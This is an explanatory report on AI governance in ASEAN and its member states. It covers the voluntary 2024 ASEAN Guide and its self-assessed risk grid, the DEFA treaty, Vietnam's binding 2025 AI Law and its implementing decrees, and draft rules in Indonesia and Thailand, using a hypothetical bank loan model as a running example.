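# Southeast Asian and ASEAN approaches to AI governance

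## The ASEAN Guide of 2024 and the agreements that followed it

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is an intergovernmental organisation of eleven states: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam. It was founded in 1967, and Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. Its members cooperate on trade, security and, increasingly, digital policy. Their main joint text on artificial intelligence (AI) is the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (the Guide), a voluntary manual for organisations that build or use AI systems. The members' digital ministers endorsed it in February 2024. The members have since extended the Guide to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound), and in November 2026 they signed a binding treaty on the digital economy that covers AI, among other subjects.

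ASEAN ministers decide by consensus rather than by vote, so a proposal goes ahead only when no member objects. Members also follow a principle of non-interference in one another's internal affairs. Neither principle forbids binding agreements, and ASEAN has concluded plenty, many of them on trade. But a binding text has to satisfy every government, including the one with the fewest officials to administer it. Soft law (agreed guidance that no court or regulator can enforce) is much easier to agree on, because a government can ignore the parts it dislikes. Fong (2024), in *From Paper to Practice*, a study for the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, adds that ASEAN has no central legislature and that its members differ widely in their capacity to regulate. For those reasons, Fong thinks light regulation suits the region.

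Risk-based regulation imposes more requirements on AI systems that could do more harm, so a system for diagnosing cancer must meet many more than a spam filter. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, is the standard example. It bans some uses, places legal duties on high-risk ones and enforces both with fines. ASEAN adopted the grading of risks but not the legal duties.

### How ASEAN wrote the Guide

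The idea for the guide came from action 2.7 of the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2025, the members' joint plan for digital policy. That action was a regional policy to deliver best-practice guidance on AI governance and ethics. ASEAN credits two documents as references: the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, and the European Commission's 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. It also cites the 2019 AI recommendation of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

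The Guide that ten governments endorsed in 2024 is largely based on Singapore's 2020 guidance for companies. The four parts of its framework have the same headings as the four parts of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, whose second edition appeared in January 2020, and its self-assessment form adapts one by Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission.

On 11 October 2023, Reuters reported in *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* that a confidential draft of the guide was circulating for feedback among technology firms, including Meta, IBM and Google. EU officials had toured Asian countries earlier that year to persuade governments to follow Europe's lead in regulating AI. The draft was a setback for them because it had no category of unacceptable risk and advised companies to take cultural differences between countries into account. An IBM executive welcomed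 its similarity to the voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards institute. Senior officials in three ASEAN countries told Reuters that the EU had moved to regulate AI before anyone fully understood its harms and benefits.

Reuters established that companies had the draft, but not that they changed it. Fong describes a wider consultation that included all the member states, ASEAN's dialogue partners (outside powers with formal ties to it) and industry. The officials' own views and the Singaporean model are enough to explain the guide's light-touch approach. The digital ministers endorsed the final version at a meeting that ended on 2 February 2024, and it still has no forbidden category.

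### What the Guide contains

The Guide covers "traditional" AI, meaning systems that mainly recommend, filter or predict, and excludes purely military uses. It opens with seven principles: transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability. Under transparency, a firm should disclose that it uses AI, what data the system takes in and what the system is for. Under fairness, it should test regularly for bias and correct what it finds. Under accountability, the firm that deploys a system is responsible for the system's decisions. Under human-centricity, firms should avoid "dark patterns", design tricks that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make, and should assess the effect on employment before they deploy AI at scale.

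The Guide allows exceptions to some of its recommendations. A firm whose model is too opaque to explain may explain the outcome instead, or document that the same input reliably gives the same result. It may also keep the workings of a fraud detector or trading algorithm confidential.

The framework for putting the principles into practice has four components. Internal governance covers who inside the organisation is responsible, and here the Guide mainly suggests a central, multidisciplinary ethics board to which staff can refer risky projects. In an example from Singapore's government, teams that build products on large language models may experiment freely among themselves but need approval from a central group before they let outside testers in, and again before full release. The component on human involvement contains the method for rating risk. Operations management covers five stages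 of a system's life: defining the problem, collecting data, modelling, analysing outcomes, and deploying and monitoring the system. Stakeholder communication covers notices to users, channels for complaints, and human review of fully automated decisions that may affect someone significantly.

The ASEAN Guide recommends that national governments train workers, support AI start-ups, fund research, promote software that helps firms follow the Guide, and educate the public. None of these five recommendations involves passing an AI law or appointing an AI regulator. At the regional level, the Guide proposes setting up a working group on AI governance, adapting the Guide to generative AI, and collecting case studies.

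### How an organisation rates its own system

Before collecting any data, the organisation writes down what it wants the system to achieve and checks that aim against the seven principles. It then asks how severe the harm could be, how likely it is and how many people it could affect. The organisation uses the answers to place the system on a grid of probability and severity of harm, neither of which has units. What counts as harm depends on the sector, and the threshold for severe harm is lower in a hospital than in an online shop. ASEAN lists factors to weigh: effects on lives and livelihoods, the integrity of markets, privacy, and how lasting or reversible the damage is.

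The grid classifies a system's risk by severity and probability. Risk is minimal if both are low and high if either or both are high. Read literally, these definitions fill all four cells and leave none for medium risk, so an organisation that wants a middle category has to decide for itself where to place it.

The level of risk then guides the choice of human control:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** the system only recommends and a person takes each decision, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of a model's prediction.
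- **Human-over-the-loop:** the system acts while a person supervises and can step in, like the driver of a car in self-driving mode.
- **Human-out-of-the-loop:** the system decides and nobody can override it, which is how a shopping site picks the products it recommends.

Under the ASEAN Guide, minimal-risk systems may run with almost no human oversight. Medium-risk systems need full or supervisory human control, depending on the system and the industry. High-risk systems need tight control, and the general rule is to keep a human in the loop when harm is both severe and probable. The level of control also depends on what is feasible, since no person could approve each order in high-speed trading. The Guide also warns about automation bias, the habit of clicking "approve" because the system is usually right, which can make human review a formality.

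The organisation records its reasoning and repeats the exercise as the system changes. It can do this with the 39-question form at the back of the Guide. Most questions have an empty box for the answer and suggestions that begin with "consider". The form has no score or pass mark.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank wants a model to score loan applications. Each year 100,000 creditworthy people apply, and the model wrongly turns down 3 per cent of them, or 3,000 people. A refusal can cost someone a business or a home, so severity looks high. The Guide has no threshold for whether 3 per cent is a high probability, but high severity is enough for high risk. The bank should then keep a loan officer in the loop who understands what drove each score and makes the decision. It should check whether its data under-represent people such as market traders with no payslips, and whether postcodes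 are acting as proxies for ethnicity. It should also tell applicants that a model was involved and give them a way to ask for a review.

Suppose the managers find loan officers too expensive. They could argue that the severity and probability of harm are both low, because most of the loans are small, a rejected applicant can try another lender the same afternoon, and 97 per cent of good applicants are approved. The same model would then count as a minimal-risk system and could run without a loan officer.

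Nothing in the Guide stops them. The organisation classifies itself, and nobody checks the result. It does not have to send the form to a regulator, and even an independent test of whether the model's results are reproducible is optional. The bank must still obey its country's banking and data-protection laws, which the Guide does not change, and any legal pressure on it comes from those laws.

### Cost, skills and effect

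Even an honest bank may struggle to follow the method, especially if it is small. Fong argues that the checks require technical, risk and compliance staff, and that the burden per head is heaviest for the smallest firms, which cannot spread the cost and may have to hire consultants. Fong's evidence comes from compliance with data-protection rules, so it indicates the cost of following the Guide only by analogy. The Guide concedes that a central governing body "may be too onerous for smaller companies" and suggests that such firms concentrate on the risks the body would have managed. That is sensible, but a firm without the staff for such a body may also have nobody who can judge those risks.

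Skilled people are scarce. Fong cites a 2023 estimate by ISC2, an association of cybersecurity professionals, that the world was short of four million such workers, 2.7 million of them in the Asia-Pacific region. ASEAN's two main answers are training, which governments can subsidise, and software that automates part of the checking, such as Singapore's AI Verify toolkit. The drafters also suggest that developers could help less experienced customers set up their controls, though the seller of a system would then be advising the buyer on how closely to monitor it.

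The more serious objection, which Fong raises even while defending the light-touch approach, is that a voluntary text may have no effect at all. This objection and the complaint about cost can both be right, though they seem slightly at odds because firms pay nothing unless they choose to follow the Guide. If following it is expensive and optional, the firms that do so will tend to be those that can afford to, and these may well be the firms that needed it least.

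The drafters argue that following the guide is still in a firm's interest, because good practice builds customers' trust and keeps the firm in line with international standards. Fong accepts that a reputation for safety can help a company compete abroad, but would still shift some attention to rules that apply after harm has occurred, so that victims have legal recourse. Fong acknowledges that this requires laws and institutions that some member states lack.

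When a method relies on firms to assess themselves, the results depend partly on how strictly they judge. Fong reports a 2023 survey in which Cisco asked business leaders how ready their organisations were for AI. Their answers put 71 per cent of Indonesian firms in the top two of four categories, compared with 48 per cent of Singaporean firms, although Singapore scored highest in the region on a separate index of government readiness. The Indonesian firms may be better prepared, but it is at least as plausible that the Singaporean firms have a stricter idea of what preparation involves.

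There is little evidence that anyone has used the Guide. It includes case studies of six organisations: the Philippine conglomerate Aboitiz, the Indonesian ride-hailing and payments company Gojek, the professional services firm EY, the Singaporean health start-up UCARE.AI and two arms of Singapore's government. Their practices resemble what the Guide recommends, but they do not demonstrate uptake because they were already in place when the drafters described them, and UCARE.AI had worked from Singapore's Model Framework. Later uptake is hard to count because the Guide does not require adopters to report to anyone.

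In mid-2024 Fong found specific policies on AI governance in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Cambodia, Myanmar, the Philippines and Vietnam mentioned the subject in their plans, and Fong found nothing in Brunei or Laos. The national policies partly overlap with the Guide, but this is weak evidence that the Guide influenced them, because Singapore's framework came first and the Guide was copied from it. Vietnam endorsed the Guide with the other members but has since passed a binding AI law.

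### From the Expanded Guide to DEFA

The Guide's clearest effect has been on ASEAN's own agenda. It was published more than a year after the release of ChatGPT but left generative AI for later, listing the risks that a supplement would have to address: fluently worded mistakes, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, copyright infringement, leaks of memorised training data, and biases that pass from one model to others built on it. It also called for a way to divide responsibility among the parties that build and use a model, and for tools such as watermarks to help people recognise AI-generated content.

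The supplement, the Expanded Guide, followed in January 2025. Its headings, which include incident reporting, testing and content provenance, largely follow a framework for generative AI that Singapore had published the year before. The Expanded Guide and the Responsible AI Roadmap of 2025 are also soft law. The roadmap runs to 2030 and is meant more for governments than for firms. In October 2025, ASEAN's leaders met in Kuala Lumpur and backed an ASEAN AI Safety Network. The network is a forum for members to share expertise and has no power over companies.

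Ministers signed the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026, after negotiations that began in September 2023. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, describes it as ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, with common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. It is due to enter into force 180 days after signing, on 13 May 2027, and will replace a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce.

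A binding treaty can still contain provisions that demand very little, so DEFA's effect on AI governance depends on what it requires. In a statement on the end of the negotiations, ASEAN (2026) lists "emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence" among the areas the framework covers, alongside the mobility of digital talent, without specifying an obligation. By contrast, the treaty bans import duties on cross-border digital transmissions, a commitment that Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news service, highlights. Anyone could tell whether a government had broken that commitment, and Cepeda's account has nothing comparable on AI. DEFA probably commits the members to cooperate on AI without creating new obligations for the firms that build or deploy it, though only the wording of the provision can confirm this.

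In September 2026, with the signing two months away, ASEAN's economic officials were still calling for a common policy on the responsible use of AI, according to VOV's *DEFA sắp được ký kết* (2026), a report by Vietnam's national radio. This suggests that the treaty does not contain one. DEFA also does not appear to be the regional legal framework for AI that the Philippines has promised.

The treaty's design reflects the members' unequal readiness. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told reporters after the signing that countries that are ready can start a project and let others join later, so ASEAN need not wait for its slowest member. Cepeda reports that Gan gave the example of a group of countries opening data flows in particular sectors, with safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. Opening data flows this way could matter more for AI than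 the AI provision does, because developers need data. The Guide had already recommended that governments make it easier to move data across borders.

Singapore chairs ASEAN in 2027, and its plans follow the same direction. Baharudin (2026), in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, reports a programme of shared AI tools, easier use of data across borders and more AI in small firms. Analysts in China Daily's *ASEAN urged to gear up for a digital pact* (2026) would instead judge DEFA by whether member states can respond to the risks of technologies like AI. Gan named digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents as possible priorities, but these projects have little to do with responding to those risks.

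## Vietnam: a binding AI law

Vietnam passed a binding AI law less than two years after it endorsed the Guide. The National Assembly approved the Law on Artificial Intelligence, No. 134/2025/QH15 (the AI Law), on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Of the 434 deputies who took part, 429 voted in favour. The official figure of 90.7 per cent is their share of all deputies, including those who were absent.

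The law grew out of industrial policy. Vietnam's national AI strategy of 2021 set goals for research and use up to 2030 but put no duties on firms. In a 2024 resolution, the Communist Party's Politburo named AI a key driver of innovation, and in 2025 the government added AI to a list of strategic technologies, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. The first legal rules came in June 2025, in the Law on Digital Technology Industry, which was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. In late August the government asked the Ministry of Science and Technology for a separate AI law, and by late September the ministry had released a draft, which Baker McKenzie, another law firm, describes as rushed.

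Vietnam's new AI law replaces the AI provisions of the digital technology law. Article 33, in the English translation in LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025), annuls all of that law's Chapter IV, which dealt with AI, and four provisions elsewhere. Vietnam's first AI rules were therefore in force for two months. The rest of the digital technology law still applies to AI companies as technology businesses. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* also says the new law replaces the earlier AI provisions, but Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) incorrectly says they still apply alongside it.

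### Who the law covers and who assigns the risk class

The AI Law covers research, development, supply and use of AI systems in Vietnam, apart from activities purely for defence, security or cryptography. A "provider" puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, even if someone else built it. A "deployer" uses a system in its professional or commercial work, and many companies are both providers and deployers.

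The law covers foreign firms involved in AI activities "in Vietnam", but it is unclear how broadly that phrase applies. An October 2025 draft (VIBonline, 2025) expressly covered foreign firms whose systems affected the Vietnamese market or Vietnamese users, wherever the firm operated. The final text has no such clause. It very probably still covers a foreign company that sells to Vietnamese customers, since foreign providers of high-risk systems must have a legal contact point in the country. If the system needs outside certification, they must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there.

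The law divides AI systems into three risk classes. High-risk systems could cause significant damage to life, health, legal rights, the public interest or national security. The medium-risk class is based on the danger of deception rather than a moderate amount of harm, and covers systems that could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI. All other systems are low-risk.

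The provider classifies a system's risk before putting it into service. For medium or high risk, the provider must also prepare a dossier and notify the ministry through an online portal. The portal issues an identification code automatically, as Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) explains, so no official has to approve the classification first. If inspectors later find the classification wrong or dishonest, they can demand a new one or suspend the system.

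Providers have little discretion, though, over which systems count as high-risk. The law leaves that list to the prime minister, whose Decision 33 took effect on 15 August 2026. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) counts 46 entries: 31 in transport, seven in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in court proceedings. Only listed systems carry the high-risk duties, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The list can look odd, since it includes a system that assigns aircraft to boarding gates without staff approval but not one that screens job applicants.

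### Bans and duties

Unlike the Guide, the AI Law forbids some uses outright. VietNamNet reported that an early draft had a class of "unacceptable" systems. The final version drops the class but keeps most of the bans in Article 7. Nobody may use simulated people or events to deceive others systematically and cause them serious harm, or exploit the vulnerabilities of groups such as children, the elderly or ethnic minorities to harm them. The law also forbids disabling the mechanisms for human control. The broadest ban covers fake content that could seriously endanger national security or social order. The authorities will decide what counts as a danger to social order, so this ban could restrict legitimate political speech as well as fraud.

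Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical documents and logs, and design the system so that people can supervise it and intervene. They must explain in general terms how the system works, without revealing source code or trade secrets, though inspectors may ask for logs and training data. Deployers must use the system for its intended purpose, watch for new risks and ensure that people can intervene.

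A high-risk system also needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets these requirements, before it goes into service and again after any significant change. The provider may assess most of the systems on the list itself or hire an accredited body to do it, but some must have outside certification, such as a robot that treats patients without a health worker confirming each adjustment.

The rules on labels and incidents also apply to systems that are not on the high-risk list. Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, and must put a machine-readable mark on generated audio, images and video. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes and tell the public about other AI-made content, including text, that people could mistake for real. Films and artworks may carry the label in a way that does not spoil them. After a serious incident, providers and deployers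 have 72 hours to send a first report if the matter is urgent and five working days if it is not, with a follow-up within 15 days. The authorities can then order the firm to suspend or recall the system.

### The bank's loan model under Vietnamese law

The hypothetical bank from the discussion of the Guide runs its loan-scoring model under its own name, so it is both provider and deployer. The official list of high-risk systems covers automated lending only when three conditions all hold, according to LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The system must make the final decision to grant or refuse credit, the bank must act on that decision without independent approval by a credit officer, and the loan must reach an amount set by the State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank.

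The model is therefore not high-risk if the bank keeps its loan officers. In the Guide, by contrast, the high rating comes first and the loan officer is the remedy for it. Both texts encourage the bank to leave the decision to a person. But the Vietnamese rule has a weakness, because the list does not define "independent" approval. An officer who approves whatever the screen shows might formally satisfy the condition.

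Suppose the managers do remove the officers. For loans above the threshold, the bank now has duties that the Guide left to its own judgement:

| | The Guide | The AI Law, for a listed system |
|---|---|---|
| Risk rating | The bank rates itself and need not tell anyone | The list determines the rating, and the bank files a dossier and notifies the ministry |
| Check before launch | The bank chooses its own tests | The bank must pass a conformity assessment, which it may carry out itself |
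| Human control | An officer should make the decision | Staff must be able to supervise and intervene, but need not approve each loan |
| Serious incidents | The bank need not report to a regulator | The bank must report within the legal deadlines |
| Compensation | The Guide leaves this to other laws | The bank pays for damage even if it followed the rules |

For loans below the threshold, the model stays off the list even if nobody reviews its decisions. The managers' argument that most of the loans are small could therefore be legally sufficient in Vietnam, and a high threshold would exempt most consumer lending. The central bank has also drafted a circular on AI in banking, which Baker McKenzie (2026) expected it to issue during 2026.

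Even with its system off the list, the bank must explain the system to the authorities if there are signs that it has broken the law or affected people's rights, and must report serious incidents. A faulty update that rejected every applicant from one province might be an incident, but wrongly refusing a steady 3 per cent of good applicants probably is not.

Compensation is potentially the most expensive of the new duties. Tilleke & Gibbins describe it as strict liability that applies even when the provider has complied in full. Article 29, however, makes the deployer pay, and the deployer can recover the money from the provider only if the two have agreed to that. The exceptions are damage the victim caused deliberately, force majeure and emergencies. A rejected loan applicant would presumably still have to show that the refusal caused a loss, which will be hard for someone who found a slightly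 more expensive loan elsewhere.

The Guide offers the applicant more than the AI Law in one respect, because it suggests that a person review automated refusals. The AI Law entitles the applicant to general information about how the system works, but not to a review or to the reasons for the refusal.

### Differences from the EU AI Act

Rajah & Tann find that Vietnam took many of the law's concepts from the EU AI Act. The similarity is clear in the definitions of provider and deployer and in the conformity assessment, but the EU would treat the loan model differently. It classifies systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The size of the loan does not affect this classification, and neither does a loan officer's signature, because scoring a person involves profiling. The EU also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk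 system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

The EU act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, that sets duties for the companies that develop them. Vietnam's main implementing decree, Decree 142, classifies only AI systems. According to index.vn, it covers a model only as a component of a particular system, so a company that releases only a model has no risk class to assign.

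Vietnam is stricter than the EU on compensation. The EU act leaves the question of who pays for damage to other laws, whereas a deployer in Vietnam can owe compensation without having done anything wrong.

### "Management for development"

Vietnamese officials call their approach "management for development", meaning that regulation should help the industry grow as well as control it. The law's structure reflects both aims, with seven of its 35 articles dealing with classifying and managing risk and ten with infrastructure, data, technology, training and support for firms.

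Firms can test new systems in a sandbox, a trial under official supervision. The results can count towards a conformity assessment, and the authorities may reduce or waive other duties based on them. VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) says the decree sets up three levels of sandbox. Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026) reports that Vietnamese generative AI systems that meet the conditions have legal protection during the trial.

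The law also creates a National AI Development Fund, which can draw on the state budget, donations and other lawful sources. The fund may invest in computing infrastructure, core technology, companies and training, and the law allows for some of these investments to fail. The ministry planned to draft a separate decree on the fund in 2026, according to VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund*.

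Start-ups and small firms get free sample dossiers, self-assessment tools and help with the cost of conformity assessment. Those with feasible projects can also get vouchers for computing power, data and Vietnamese-language models. If funded, this support addresses Fong's worry about small firms more concretely than anything in the Guide. The law also aims for technological independence by requiring important AI applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure. The prime minister decides which applications those are.

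Vietnam's promotion of AI can conflict with its regulation of AI. According to the State Bank of Vietnam, a national strategy with a goal for 2045 promotes automated credit scoring based on customer records, open data and third-party data. Decision 33 treats the same technology as high-risk when it replaces the loan officer on loans above a certain size. The Ministry of Science and Technology has to balance the two aims because it leads both AI promotion and supervision. Other ministries share the work in their own sectors, and Vietnam has no independent AI regulator.

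### Implementing decrees, fines and deadlines

When the law took effect, lawyers pointed out that it left much of the practical detail to later regulations. It did not further define "significant damage" or set a deadline for incident reports. Decree 142, in force since 1 May 2026, supplied some of the missing detail. It sets criteria for classification, exempts many internal tools, office software and creative uses from the higher classes, and sets reporting deadlines, which are looser than those in the draft, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026). Decision 33 then supplied the list.

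In June, the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins was still waiting for guidance on how to carry out a conformity assessment. It found that the decree did not clarify how the local presence rule applies to services from abroad. The portal that firms must use to notify the ministry had not yet opened.

The largest gap concerns fines. Article 29 provides for administrative penalties and criminal prosecution but gives no amounts, and it leaves the government to set the administrative penalties. The draft that VietNamNet described would have allowed fines of up to 2 per cent of a firm's previous-year revenue. The EU's ceiling for banned uses is 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

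Decree 401, a new decree on penalties, does not clearly fill the gap. It takes effect on 22 December 2026 and caps fines for organisations at 200 million dong, less than US$8,000, according to Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026). The decree concerns the digital technology industry. *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026), a report by the government's online newspaper, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, lists offences that include failing to supply data to an industry database and obstructing lawful technology work. None of the offences it lists is specific to the AI Law, and Article 33 removed the AI chapter from the digital technology law, so the decree probably does not cover breaches of the AI Law. Separately, the Ministry of Public Security has proposed tougher penalties for deepfakes in a draft decree on cybersecurity and personal data, according to Viet Nam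 News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026).

The deadlines also make it unlikely that there will be much enforcement before March 2027. Most systems that were running when the law took effect have until 1 March 2027 to comply, and those in healthcare, education and finance have until 1 September 2027. In the meantime, the authorities can suspend a system only if it poses a risk of serious damage. Decision 33 sets the same deadlines for listed systems that were running before 15 August 2026. Listed systems launched in the following six months have until 1 March 2027, whatever their sector. A bank that launched an automated loan model in October 2026 must therefore comply six months earlier than a rival whose model was already running in July.

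## Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines: strategies and draft rules

Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines are home to about two-thirds of ASEAN's people. Each adopted a national AI strategy or roadmap between 2020 and 2022, but none had a general AI law when Vietnam passed one in December 2025. Older laws on data protection and electronic transactions covered AI only in part, and most other AI rules were guidance.

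### Indonesia's strategy and roadmap

Indonesia's national AI strategy covers 2020 to 2045. The government wants the country to be rich by 2045, the centenary of independence. In August 2025, the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs published its shorter plan for carrying out the strategy as a white paper. The OECD's entry on the plan, *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026), lists food security, health, education, finance and public administration among the priority uses.

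One target of Indonesia's national AI roadmap is to train 100,000 people in AI a year. About 70 per cent would be end users and 30 per cent developers, and fewer than a third of the developers would be specialists, according to GovInsider's *Indonesia unveils national AI roadmap*. That would mean about 9,000 specialists a year.

The ministry then turned the plan into a draft presidential regulation (Perpres), which the president issues and which ranks below a law passed by parliament. Reuters' *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programmes* (2026) describes a draft that applies AI to President Prabowo Subianto's priorities, above all a US$15 billion programme of free meals. AI would design regional menus, monitor kitchen hygiene and detect irregularities. Tens of thousands of children in the programme suffered food poisoning in 2025, and police arrested its head in June 2026. Derwin Suhartono,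 a professor of AI in Jakarta, told Reuters that the government's use of AI was so far "all rhetoric".

The draft puts the potential gain from AI at US$366 billion, or 12 per cent of GDP, by 2030. *Building trust in the algorithm* (2026), by the law firm ABNR, attributes the same dollar figure to a 2023 report by the consultancy Kearney. A 2025 report for the telecoms company Indosat put the gain at no more than US$140 billion. The two estimates may not measure quite the same thing, but the gap between them is wide enough to treat both as guesses.

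According to Fitrianggraeni and Putri's summary of the draft, the minister of communication and digital affairs would lead a national task force to coordinate the ministries. Danantara, the state investment fund, would lead the financing, including a "sovereign AI fund". Foreign and local investors would have to include plans to develop local talent in every strategic investment.

### What binds Indonesian firms now

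The ministry's first AI rules were a circular on ethics, No. 9 of 2023. It asks businesses to respect values such as inclusivity, transparency and accountability, to prevent discrimination, and not to let AI decide the broad category of "matters concerning humanity". Within days, Hadi (2023) reported analysts' criticism of the circular in *Indonesia's AI guideline toothless and ineffective, analysts say*.

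Indonesia's enforceable duties on AI come from general laws. The Electronic Information and Transactions Law treats software that acts automatically as an "electronic agent" operated by a person, so liability falls on the people and companies behind an AI system. The law firm ABNR doubts that this definition suits systems that adapt and act with some autonomy, and no court has yet tested it. The Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 also applies to AI, but as of October 2025 the government had not issued its implementing rules or set up the supervisory body it requires.

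Indonesia's Financial Services Authority (OJK) has published more specific AI governance guidance for banks, which is meant as a minimum standard. It includes human oversight at every stage and a risk classification method that follows the EU AI Act.

### The ethics draft of January 2026

A second draft presidential regulation, dated 27 January 2026, would replace the circular's general values with a procedure. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, it has three classes of risk:

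- **Unacceptable risk** covers uses that threaten users' safety and human rights. The examples are social scoring and real-time face recognition in public places without a legal basis.
- **High risk** covers systems that use sensitive categories of personal data, or that could significantly affect rights, safety or areas such as employment, health, policing and access to finance.
- **Low risk** covers systems that pose little or no threat, such as a chatbot that gives out office hours.

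Under the Indonesian draft, the hypothetical bank's loan model would be high-risk both because it uses personal financial data and because it affects access to finance. This would be true even if the bank kept a loan officer, and regardless of the size of the loan, so the draft is broader here than Vietnam's list.

However, a high-risk classification would place much lighter obligations on the bank than in Vietnam. The summary on Mondaq suggests bias tests, audit trails and human oversight as precautions that such systems may need, but it describes no licence or outside certification. The draft's firm requirements are for ministries, other public institutions and "sector actors" to monitor how AI ethics are applied. They may do so through companies' self-assessments, regular reports by sector, complaint handling and a shared monitoring system, which the draft does not detail. A ministry that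 receives a complaint may pass it to the company concerned, whereas Vietnam requires the company to report serious incidents.

Defence and security uses are exempt from the monitoring, as is non-commercial research. Everyone else would have two years to prepare.

The draft also cannot include penalties, because only a law can impose legal sanctions in Indonesia (Juwita, 2025, *AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next move*). Unlike the ASEAN Guide, the regulation would formally oblige ministries to act, but a company that ignored it would be punished only if it had also broken another law.

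### The missed deadlines

The ministry first planned to issue the roadmap by mid-2025, then by October, then in early 2026. In June 2026 both drafts were with the State Secretariat, which prepares documents for the president. On 28 July the deputy minister, Nezar Patria, said that the ministries had finished their review and that only presidential approval remained, according to MLex's *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026).

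Prabowo had apparently not signed either draft by mid-November. Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026), a 31 October report, described the government as still working on the roadmap and the ethics rules.

Some of the delay came from disagreement over which aspects of AI to regulate first and how to divide the work among ministries. Wahyudi Djafar, who wrote parts of the roadmap regulation, told Reuters that Meta, IBM and Microsoft had contributed to it, and *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (Juwita, 2026) reported pressure from American firms. This does not establish that the companies delayed the signature, since the ministry had missed two deadlines before the January 2026 ethics draft existed.

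The delay may be a drawback even for people who want less regulation. In October 2025 the minister, Meutya Hafid, advised government institutions not to use AI until they had internal rules, which they were to write after the roadmap came out. Any institution that followed the advice has been waiting to use AI since then.

### Adjustable rules or a law

Nezar defends short-term policy by arguing that nobody can predict AI far ahead. In Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026), he says a ten-year policy could be too slow to change, and cites generative AI as a technology that surprised even its developers. In October he added that the government should map developments first so that regulation does not become too burdensome.

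Three days after the first of those reports, The Jakarta Post's editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) argued that executive orders and decrees alone are not enough for a technology this consequential. The lack of penalties is a good reason to agree.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because Nezar objects to fixing the details for a decade, and a law need not do that. Vietnam's parliament passed general duties and left the list of high-risk systems to the prime minister, who can revise it without a new vote. The Indonesian decree has also not been quick so far. The ministry finished its roadmap draft in August 2025, the same month Vietnam's government asked for a separate AI law, which was in force seven months later.

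MLex reports that the ministry plans to draft a law after the presidential regulation, but parliament may act sooner. *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* (Putra, 2026) reports that, on 17 November 2026, the House commission responsible for information policy proposed an AI bill for the 2027 legislative programme. Its deputy chair, Dave Laksono, said that Indonesia was falling behind Malaysia and Singapore. Singapore's best-known AI framework, however, is voluntary.

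The bill is at a very early stage. Bob Hasan, who chairs the House's legislation body, said it could join the short-term list only if it had an academic paper, the study that accompanies an Indonesian bill. Otherwise it would go on the medium-term list. The commission also has bills on cybersecurity and broadcasting to finish, so a law in 2027 looks unlikely.

### Thailand

Thailand's cabinet approved the National AI Strategy and Action Plan for 2022–2027 in July 2022. The plan's five parts cover ethics and regulation, infrastructure, skills, research, and the use of AI by government and business. Its targets were to train 30,000 people within six years and to produce 48 billion baht in economic and social benefits by 2027. The prime minister chairs the national AI committee, and the ministries responsible for the digital economy and for science share the work under it.

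Two agencies linked to the digital ministry then drafted quite different texts, neither of which became law. In 2022 the Office of the National Digital Economy and Society Commission proposed a royal decree, modelled on the EU's plans, that sorted AI systems into prohibited, high-risk and limited-risk categories. In 2023 the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA) proposed an act to promote AI through sandboxes, data sharing and standard contracts.

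In May 2025, ETDA put new draft principles for a single law to public consultation until 9 June. The principles keep the categories of banned and high-risk uses but leave each sector's regulator to list them. The Bank of Thailand would therefore largely determine whether the bank's loan model was high-risk. This lets people who know an industry decide, but if a regulator never writes a list, no system in its sector would count as high-risk.

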